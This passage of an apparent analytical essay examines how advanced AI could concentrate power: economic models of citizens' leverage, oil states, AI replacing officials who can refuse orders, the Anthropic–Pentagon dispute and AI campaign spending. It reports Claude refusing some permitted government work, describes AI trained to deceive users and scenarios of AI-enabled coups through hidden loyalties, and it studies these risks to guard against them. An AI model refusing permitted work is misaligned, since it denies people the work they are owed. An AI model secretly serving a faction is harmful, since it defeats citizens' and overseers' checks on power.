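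Automation could lower q, perhaps to zero if a government's machines could put down any revolt. People without the vote would then get neither the vote nor payments. The model can't be used to predict whether people who already have the vote would keep it once nobody feared them, because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can withdraw it. They defend this by arguing that once parties have formed, it is difficult to exclude people again. But their own history includes a counterexample. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then disenfranchised 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup the year after.

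### Evidence from revolutions and wars

It is hard to test whether the threat of revolution causes reform, because a recession or a political crisis might cause both riots and reform. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, dealt with this by looking at revolutions abroad. A revolution in France could frighten Denmark's rulers, but Danish politics would not have caused it. They studied 12 western European countries from 1820 to 1938, and allowed for income, education, urbanisation, war and several other possible causes.

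One extra revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe increased the share of potential voters who had the vote by just under 2 percentage points. In the study's equation, about 94 per cent of any change carries over to the next year, so a threat that stayed one event higher every year would raise the share by around 33 points in the long run. The effect of a single event would fade. Nearby events had more effect than distant ones, as one would expect if elites were responding to the news. The data gave some support to war as a cause of wider voting rights, but little to rising income and education, which many people credit with bringing democracy.

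The British reform of 1832 allows a more local test. Rural labourers rioted across England between the elections of 1830 and 1831. In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the share of seats that supporters of reform won in 1831. They found that the violence helped the reformers win the election that made the reform possible.

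In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues combine this work with research on Africa, where drought can lead to riots by driving hungry people into crowded cities. In Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), the researchers estimate that riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. This is a large effect, though drought could also weaken a government in ways unrelated to riots.

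*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) compared the history of conscription and suffrage across countries since the Napoleonic wars. It found that conscription made states more likely to extend the vote to more men, but only in wartime, when the conscripts were mobilised. Governments may have been rewarding soldiers for their service, or they may have been afraid of large numbers of armed men. In either case, conscription had this effect only when the government needed its conscripts.

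These studies are fairly convincing evidence that ordinary people have gained rights when they were useful or dangerous to those in power. But the studies are about gaining rights, and to predict what automation would do to existing democracies, we would want to know what happens when a government's need for its citizens shrinks.

### A small model of concessions

A simple calculation shows how a shrinking need could matter. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate.

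Suppose a ruler collects revenue R, and a share s of it comes from sources that don't depend on citizens, such as taxes on highly automated companies. Concessions like fair courts and good public services cost the ruler K a year. The ruler could save K by repressing people instead, but they would strike, evade taxes, emigrate or work less hard, and a fraction d of the citizen-based revenue would disappear. Concessions are worth keeping as long as

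(1 − s)dR > K.

With R = 100, d = 0.4 and K = 15, the ruler keeps the concessions until s reaches 0.625.

| Share of revenue not dependent on citizens | Revenue lost through repression | Cost of concessions | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 36 | 15 | Concessions |
| 0.50 | 20 | 15 | Concessions |
| 0.625 | 15 | 15 | Equal |
| 0.80 | 8 | 15 | Repression |

The ruler's behaviour doesn't change as s rises from 0.10 to 0.60, so a long period in which automation seems to do no political harm would be weak evidence that it never will.

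The model also helps show whether abundance would protect people. If revenue rose tenfold and concessions still cost 15, the ruler would keep them until s reached 0.96. In a rich enough state, decent treatment might cost so little that almost any remaining dependence on citizens would justify it. But if people wanted a proportionate share of the new wealth, K would rise to 150 and the threshold would return to 0.625. A ruler who mainly wants power may also weigh the loss of control that concessions bring, and more money does not reduce that loss.

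Most rich democracies are probably well below any such threshold. In the average OECD country, corporate taxes brought in 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, and even that money depends on companies whose employees can strike. Consumption taxes complicate the calculation because, if people lived on state benefits, a sales tax would mostly return the government's own money to it. Revenue that appeared to come from citizens would then give them no leverage.

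The model leaves out elections, law, values and revolt, which provide most of people's protection in a democracy. It also assumes a single ruler who gets to choose, whereas a democratic government consists of many people who need votes and can't simply decide to repress everyone. For a democracy, (1 − s)dR is better understood as one of several deterrents to politicians weakening people's rights. If it falls to zero, those rights depend more on the other protections.

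### Oil states as a test

Oil states come closest to showing what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' money. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, including outside the Middle East. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. In his book *The Oil Curse* (2012), Ross wrote that oil states were 50 per cent more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers.

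Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A badly governed country may rely on oil because little else succeeds there, in which case bad government causes the reliance. They therefore used data going back as far as 1800 to test whether each country became more authoritarian over time as it relied more on resources. They found no such pattern, and in many versions of the test, countries became more democratic.

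In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data. They accepted that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry, and the same data showed that oil made transitions to democracy less likely from about 1980 onwards.

If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. An AI company that kept most of its profits would resemble the foreign oil companies, and the government would still need other taxpayers. A government that taxed AI profits heavily, or owned the companies, would be closer to a modern oil state. Andersen and Ross's result is about autocracies that fail to become democratic, so it does not show that oil destroys democracies. Drago and Laine cite more direct evidence on existing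 democracies. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

Norway is the usual example. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said it may have succeeded because its institutions were strong enough when the money arrived, or because it relied on oil less than other oil states do. Quoting from memory, she put oil at about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. The order is right, but the shares vary a lot over time and between Gulf states. Norway's share moves with oil and gas prices, and Kuwait's is around 90 per cent. In Saudi Arabia, oil provided about 60 per cent of revenue in 2024, according to the finance ministry's accounts, below the 75 per cent that Drago and Laine give.

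We can't tell from one country which explanation is right, especially as they are connected. Norway saves its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and generally spends only about what the fund is expected to earn. Ordinary taxes therefore still pay for most public spending. Norway's institutions helped keep the government dependent on taxpayers, which may in turn have helped keep the institutions healthy. This would be hard to copy in a fully automated economy, because there would be few wages left to tax.

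Countries with similar oil income can also treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle controlled the oil money.

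Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which gave Oman's rulers a reason to build a welfare state. Omanis got much better services but not democracy, much as Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict for a persistent threat. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI. Rulers who made concessions under threat could withdraw them later, and better surveillance and autonomous weapons would make a revolt less likely to succeed.

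### Would labour's share of income disappear?

Automation has not yet removed workers' economic importance. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at around 60 per cent and say it has been stable for over a century. A narrower official measure, which covers only nonfarm businesses, fell from around 65 per cent in the late 1940s to around 55 per cent by 2025. Much of that fall came before 2015, so today's AI systems can't have caused that part.

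The evidence on jobs is mixed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. AI systems have improved a lot since then. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen relative to that of older workers. Neither study found anything close to workers losing their leverage, though young people may be among the first to lose some of it.

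The effect of full automation depends on how easily capital can replace labour. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an early version of part of Drago and Laine's argument, points out that capital here includes factories and data centres as well as money. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily capital and labour can replace each other. In the standard model, if capital per worker grows by a factor k, the ratio of capital's income to labour's is multiplied by k^((σ − 1)/σ). The table assumes that labour starts with 60 per cent of income.

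| Elasticity of substitution | Labour share after capital per worker grows 10-fold | After it grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 99% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% |
| Perfect substitutes | 13% | 1.5% |

When σ is below 1, adding machines makes workers the scarce input, and they gain from it. Most estimates for past economies are in this range. If machines could do everything that workers do, σ would be very high and workers would have no such advantage.

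The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used this reasoning in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong that owners of capital were bound to take a growing share of income in the past. But they think he would be right about a fully automated economy. Unless governments taxed capital heavily, they argue, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the economy became fully automated.

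Critics questioned whether today's property rights would survive such a change. If AI systems or governments were powerful enough to ignore ordinary citizens, they might ignore ordinary shareholders too. This objection makes Trammell and Patel's prediction less certain, but it is little reason to worry less about concentrated power, because the shares would have passed to someone strong enough to take them.

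People might also keep paying for human work because a human does it, as they already do for live music. If owners spent a tenth of their income on such services, labour's share couldn't fall below about a tenth. That could support a comfortable life for many people, but it wouldn't give them much leverage, because a strike by musicians and waiters wouldn't stop the power stations. Drago and Laine argue that parents may always want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

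A group's leverage can therefore differ from its share of national income. Leverage depends on how much damage people could do by refusing to work and how hard they would be to replace. A few technicians with a small share of national income might have a lot of leverage if nobody else could repair the data centres.

### Voters without jobs

Qureshi suggested to Hadshar that pensioners and unemployed people contribute little to the economy but still have the vote, perhaps because people now believe that everyone deserves a say. Hadshar agreed that values matter, but she did not want to rely on them. Only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, and beliefs may change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. She also did not want everyone's vote to depend on the choice of a company head who had taken over the world.

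Pensioners keep the vote after they stop working, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that people would keep their political rights if the economy didn't need them. Pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and any government that tried to disenfranchise pensioners would have to deal with those workers. No country has ever had a population in which nearly everyone was economically unnecessary. However, Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values probably helped women get the vote. If people with power sometimes share it without being forced to, they may also sometimes keep sharing it.

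Habit could protect people for a while. Qureshi mentioned the writer Anton Leicht's idea that values and institutions might hold up well in the early years of automation and weaken later. A generation of leaders who had never needed voters' work or taxes might start to wonder why they should listen to voters. Hadshar thought this worry was reasonable, and added that the small aid budgets of rich countries cast doubt on how much their leaders care about poor people even now.

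She replies similarly to the example of Norway. Strong institutions are a reason for optimism about today's democracies, but they have only worked in economies that depended on human labour. When the invention of farming let people accumulate wealth and pass it on, societies became much more hierarchical. An equally large change, to an economy that no longer depends on human labour, could affect even institutions that survived the discovery of oil.

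### Redistribution

Voters who lost their jobs would have good reason to demand a share of the new wealth, and Hadshar expects governments to give them some. She thinks AI companies might capture governments quickly enough to prevent this, but she does not think that is the most likely outcome. Redistribution within rich countries would do little for people elsewhere. Workers in a poor country that had lost its export markets could not vote in the country that taxed the AI companies.

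Drago and Laine are more pessimistic about redistribution, even within rich countries. They argue that a state that taxed AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind competitors that invested in more AI instead. It is unclear how strong this pressure would be, because rich democracies already spend a lot on pensions and health care while competing with states that spend less.

Even generous payments would not restore the leverage people had lost. Hadshar points out that a state benefit is easier to take away than the ability to work, which a government can't confiscate even if it locks the person up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution would reverse the leverage taxpayers have over a government that needs their money, because nearly everyone would depend on the government for their income. People who fell out with the state would also find it harder to move to another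 one than workers do to change employers.

Alaska is a small example of how weak a claim people may have on money they didn't earn, even when most of them want it and can vote. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the dividend is very popular. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half because oil revenue had fallen, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Voters then elected a governor who promised to restore the full payment, but the legislature didn't fund it in full. Alaskans kept the vote and a dividend, so this falls short of disempowerment.

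Some forms of redistribution would be harder to reverse than others. Giving people shares in AI companies, for example, could make them less dependent on yearly government budgets. But a government strong enough to ignore its citizens could still confiscate the shares. Redistribution therefore works well against poverty, but does much less to address citizens' loss of leverage over the government, unless they still have some other way to make it keep its promises.

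### Manual workers and the order of automation

Workers might gain leverage before they lose it. AI can already do a lot of office work, but robots are less capable of many physical jobs, so electricians, builders and nurses may become more valuable for a time. Hadshar thinks this could raise manual workers' wages and draw many other people into manual work. She hopes these workers would use the opportunity to strengthen institutions before their own jobs were automated.

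In economic models, wages can rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified path of this kind, inspired by the work of Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that workers will be safe later.

The period of higher leverage might not help everyone. If many former office workers moved into manual jobs, they would compete with the people already doing them and might hold wages down. Workers whom AI companies urgently needed, such as the electricians who wire data centres, would have the most leverage, and they might use it to get better pay for themselves. Companies would also have a strong reason to automate the work of any group that could stop production. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in human skills as soon as they think machines will replace people,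 which could shorten the period further.

Hadshar is very unsure how long these changes would take and in what order they would come, which is one reason she gives them less attention than nearer risks. She also doubts that voters would make the best use of the time. People worried about losing their incomes may press for larger payments without thinking to ask for the checks on power that would matter once they lived on those payments.

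## Replacing the officials, police and soldiers who can refuse orders

Even a government that didn't need its citizens' taxes would still need people to carry out its decisions. Soldiers, police officers and tax inspectors can refuse an order, leak it to the press, resign over it or carry it out badly. This gives them leverage that ordinary taxpayers don't have. If AI systems did the work of these soldiers and officials, leaders would have much less reason to care whether anyone objected.

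### How refusal limits rulers

In September 1972 President Nixon's counsel, John Dean, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of several hundred people who worked for or supported Nixon's election opponent, and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked it in a safe. Nixon could dismiss Walters, but he would still have needed other officials to carry out the investigations.

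A refusal can matter even when it only delays an order. In October 1973 Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned, but the next official in line carried out the order. The resignations showed the public that something was wrong, and within two weeks Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor. He left office the following August.

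The more people a plan needs, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose each person involved in an illegal plan independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes a plan involving n people is then 0.99^n.

| Workers needed | Chance of no exposure if they are people | Chance if they are copies of one AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99% |

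The last column assumes that copies of a model respond identically to the same order, so five hundred copies are no more likely to expose the plan than one. The numbers are invented, and real officials influence each other, as one resignation may encourage more, or fear may keep everyone quiet. But a leader with human staff still has to worry about the least cooperative of them.

### Protest and defection

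Refusal matters most when a government orders its forces to act against a crowd. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared over 100 nonviolent campaigns with over 200 violent ones during the twentieth century, and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) had earlier set out to explain why unarmed movements had recently won political concessions in countries such as Serbia, Georgia and Nepal, while violent insurgencies dragged on in some of the same countries.

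This is partly because crowds can win over the people who are supposed to stop them. In an interview for Harvard's Belfer Center, Chenoweth said that numbers matter because they can provoke shifts in loyalty, and gave the example of Serbia in 2000. Slobodan Milošević claimed to have won an election that most people thought he had lost. When huge crowds converged on Belgrade, most of the police soon stopped resisting them. The Peace Science Digest suggests that foreign governments make it easier for people who want to defect to leave the country, because violent repression depends so heavily on security forces complying.

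A few defections may not be enough to stop a government. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. The government imprisoned him and sent other units, which killed at least hundreds of people. It is also hard to tell how often defections bring down a government, because soldiers may defect when they see it is falling anyway.

Critics have also questioned the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns. Alexei Anisin argued in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) that the data left out relevant campaigns and did not properly account for those in which unarmed people rioted. If rioting contributed to some of the successes, the data give less support to strictly peaceful protest. This matters less for the claim that governments depend on their forces' cooperation, because rioters too can frighten or persuade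 the police.

Protest has also become less successful. *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, which describes a newer version of the data covering 1945 to 2013, found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had declined since 2001. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* reports Chenoweth's finding that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and only 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Harvard's Ash Center, where Chenoweth works, says that since 2010 governments have defeated about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy. This doesn't contradict Chenoweth's figures, which cover a different kind of movement.

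Chenoweth's article *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* attributes the decline mainly to changes in the movements, and *Newsworthy* cites their smaller size as part of the reason. The decline began long before AI could do much police work, so AI can't have started it. Automation would still weaken a check that already works less well than it used to. A large crowd could disrupt an automated state by blocking roads or refusing to work, but it couldn't persuade a machine to change sides unless someone had designed the machine to be persuadable.

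### How AI could make loyal staff available

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They note that mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI exists yet. They describe three ways such AI could let a few people do without human supporters.

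One is *open loyalty* to whoever holds an office. Heads of state often command the armed forces, so a president's request that military AI obey the president might sound reasonable. If developers trained the AI to follow both the law and the president, without making clear which comes first, it might carry out some illegal orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect officials to insist on legal safeguards in normal times, but fear that a war or another emergency would weaken those safeguards.

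AI could also have a *hidden loyalty*, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while advancing someone else's interests, most likely those of an executive at the company that built it. Developers can already train AI to deceive its users about its aims, but the deception is basic and easy to discover. Better AI might hide its aims better, but it would also help auditors look for them. Auditors would be at a disadvantage if the company had much better AI than they did, or if they could not examine how the company had trained its models.

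Finally, a few people might have *exclusive access* to the most capable systems. Executives and senior officials might exempt themselves from restrictions like those OpenAI placed on GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. They could then get better strategic advice than anyone trying to check their power, and would find it easier to obtain AI that was openly or secretly loyal to them.

These possibilities don't all depend on the same institutions failing. A legislature could ban open loyalty in military AI and still miss hidden loyalty. Competition between developers would reduce exclusive access, but wouldn't stop a president from demanding obedience from whichever system the government bought. The argument rests on scenarios rather than observed cases, so it is stronger evidence that such a coup is possible than that it is likely.

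### Ignoring legal limits without a coup

A leader could use obedient AI for much less dramatic purposes. Forethought points out that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let them use these powers much more, including against chosen opponents. For example, American agencies already buy commercial data on people's movements without a warrant. A few hundred analysts can't study everyone in such data, but millions of AI analysts might be able to.

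Replacing staff would also remove their discretion. If an AI system had run tax audits in 1972, Dean could have given it a list of names and a plausible reason for each audit. Each audit might have looked legal on its own, and perhaps nobody inside the service would have seen the pattern. The problem would be worse in bodies that are meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

Court rulings depend on cooperation as well. When a judge orders an agency to stop collecting certain records, the agency's lawyers have to explain the ruling, its managers have to change their instructions, and its technicians have to turn off the collection. If the collection continued, any of them could reveal it. If AI systems that put the leader's instructions first did this work instead, the leader could announce that the agency was complying and change nothing. The court would keep its formal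 power, but the judge might never learn that the ruling had no effect.

Officials' discretion isn't always good for democracy. In the 1950s many officials in the American South refused to carry out court rulings against racial segregation, and President Eisenhower had to send soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce one. AI staff that reliably followed the law, and kept records that courts and legislators could inspect, might obey judges better than people do. Automation is therefore most dangerous when a leader controls the AI's instructions and can keep others from examining its work.

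### Evidence from China

The main empirical study of AI and political control, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examines facial recognition, a much simpler technology than the one Forethought has in mind. It matches 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news stories, with purchases of facial-recognition AI by police and other public security agencies. It identifies these purchases from about 3 million government contracts. One police contract in Heilongjiang province was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

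They first tested whether unrest led to purchases by comparing each prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) with itself over time. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies. Something else, such as fast economic growth, could have increased both unrest and purchases, so the researchers also looked at unrest that depended on the weather. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped predict whether a place had unrest too. Apart from its effect on unrest, the weather gives officials little reason to buy facial recognition. This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

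Finding out whether the AI worked was harder because police bought more of it where there was unrest, so a simple comparison could make AI look like the cause. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest rose in each place during weather that usually increases it. One standard deviation more police AI reduced that rise by about a quarter, and AI combined with more surveillance cameras cut it by at least half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing rather than from having a modern local government.

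The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the calculation it is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The AI was also not assigned to prefectures at random, so those that bought more of it may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked several possible differences, including local leaders' chances of promotion and earlier unrest, and none seemed to explain the result.

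Companies benefited from the demand. In the two years after winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some were for commercial customers, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that political control and AI innovation can reinforce each other. But they infer the political motive from the timing of contracts, because they cannot observe officials' motives directly.

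The study also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. This is the closest the study comes to showing AI replacing people who could refuse orders. But it doesn't show that the people who weren't hired would have refused any, and officers still had to make the arrests. The study is therefore much better evidence that AI increases the state's capacity than that it gives leaders more loyal staff.

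The results are a poor guide to how much AI would strengthen a democratic government. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, and they suggest the effect may matter most outside democracies. In a democracy, people can protest legally, courts can restrict what the police buy, and voters can punish a government that spies on them. Those protections would matter less if the government had already learned to evade them in the ways described above.

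### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

As AI takes over government work, some of the power to refuse may pass from officials to the companies that supply the AI. Anthropic tested how far that power went in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

The department began using Claude in March 2025. It signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic that July, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. In September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's later court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, says the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims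 In The Northern District Of California* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported these bans because he thought AI surveillance could give the government vastly more information about Americans and that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that act without human control.

At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused in public. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 4 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The government normally uses this label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which disagreed.

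| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by 2 to 1 |
| Who counts as a risk | An adversary that might sabotage or subvert systems | Anyone able to disrupt or manipulate them, whatever the motive |
| Was it retaliation? | Yes, for criticising the government | No, it followed from Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms |

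Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the Washington ruling that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing authorised work. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a supplier does. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

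The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, though other federal agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

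Anthropic's supporters can see the company as a check on the state, much like Walters with his list. "All lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds if the law doesn't yet account for what AI can do with data the government may already collect. The August ruling supports their view, since the judge found that the government had tried to make an example of a critic.

In the Pentagon's view, an unelected company is setting terms for an elected government. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, made this argument on CNBC on 20 November, in an interview that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces in part. He said that Anthropic would not let the department use its software for battlefield management or weapons development, and asked who was in the department's supply chain besides weapons developers. The restrictions he described go beyond the two in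 Anthropic's account. But his general point doesn't depend on how broad the restrictions are, because voters can replace the president who appointed Hegseth but cannot replace Amodei.

A company can decline to sell something without governing anyone. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, and Anthropic offered to help it move to other systems. By also restricting contractors, the government put pressure on a supplier it could have replaced. But a supplier's refusal is a weak check if the government can buy from a rival. Anthropic's limits would constrain the Pentagon much more if no rival had a comparable model, but one company would then have a great deal of power over national defence, and that power would need checking too.

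### Obstacles to replacing people

Armed forces usually adopt new technology slowly. The US government chose the design for the F-35 fighter in 2001, but the air force did not declare its version ready for combat until 2016. Forethought accepts that militaries will be cautious, but expects competition with other countries to speed them up. Software can also spread faster than aircraft. The Pentagon was using Claude to support operations in the Iran war about a year after it first adopted the model, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. Replacing soldiers, unlike supporting human officers, would also require robots. Tax offices and intelligence agencies do much of their work on computers, so they could replace people sooner.

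Officials also have legal duties. American soldiers swear to support the constitution and must disobey clearly unlawful orders, and Pentagon policy requires human judgment over the use of force. Lawyers and procurement officers could refuse to approve a system that obeyed one person regardless of the law. These duties offer protection while those people are in place, but far fewer people would be involved, and they would have to object before anyone had given an unlawful order. Unlike a soldier who can see the people he has been ordered to shoot, a procurement officer would have to imagine how a future president might misuse a system that currently works well.

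Unreliability would discourage honest and dishonest leaders alike from replacing people with AI, since a coup that depends on machines could fail if they made mistakes. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because Claude was not good enough. But leaders may tolerate mistakes that harm other people. A surveillance system that wrongly flags one person in ten could still frighten critics into silence. Unreliability therefore protects people better against automated armies than against automated harassment, and this protection will weaken as AI improves.

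AI systems might themselves refuse unlawful orders, especially if developers trained them to follow the law. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that takes the government's side, describes Claude refusing government work involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Anthropic later resolved these refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). They did little to defend the constitution, but they show that a model can refuse an official's instructions and that it may refuse instructions it should follow.

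A model that refused an unlawful order could be a stronger check than human staff, because all its copies would probably refuse together. But it would have to recognise the order as unlawful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that this would be hard in a constitutional crisis where authorities disagree about the law, or when the model doesn't know enough about the situation. They also expect people to be reluctant to let military AI overrule a commander who insists an order is legal.

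AI companies now have a commercial reason to offer the US government models that refuse fewer orders. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the September ruling may let the government act against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. If an AI refused an order, the government could switch to another supplier or ask the developer to retrain it. One successful change would apply to every copy, whereas a commander whose soldiers refuse has to find others who will obey, and they may refuse too.

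## How AI companies gain influence over law and public decisions

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a contract under existing laws, but AI companies also influence what the laws say. They and their owners spend money on elections and lobbying, and they know much more about AI than legislators do. Governments come to depend on the companies' systems and compete for their investment. Companies also make some decisions with large public effects by themselves, such as who may use a dangerous capability.

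Most of this is legal, and any large industry does some of it. It matters for power concentration when companies get their way against what most people want, or when nobody can overrule them afterwards.

### Campaign money in 2026

Two networks of political committees with money from the AI industry opposed each other in the US elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light federal regulation in place of differing state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Half of the $80 million it raised came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

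| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of the 48 it backed | 10 of the 17 it backed |

The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Official filings up to 20 October show less spending. According to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which summarises CNBC's count of those filings, Leading the Future had reported spending about $26 million on primaries and $8 million on general election races, and groups that want stronger safeguards had reported $32.1 million and $6.9 million. These amounts add up to about $73 million, but CNBC gave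 a total of around $78.5 million, so the breakdown seems incomplete.

Filings also leave out some of the money. Leading the Future's network includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can pay for advertisements about issues without naming its donors (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). The main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million of the $125 million the network says it raised.

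Leading the Future's higher success rate is poor evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. An analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Most of the money went to primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising can make an unknown candidate familiar.

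The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, was a candidate. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8 million against him, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. He lost with 35 per cent of the vote to the winner's 39. The side that spent less won, so money may not have decided the race. But other legislators could see that writing an AI law might bring millions of dollars of advertising against them.

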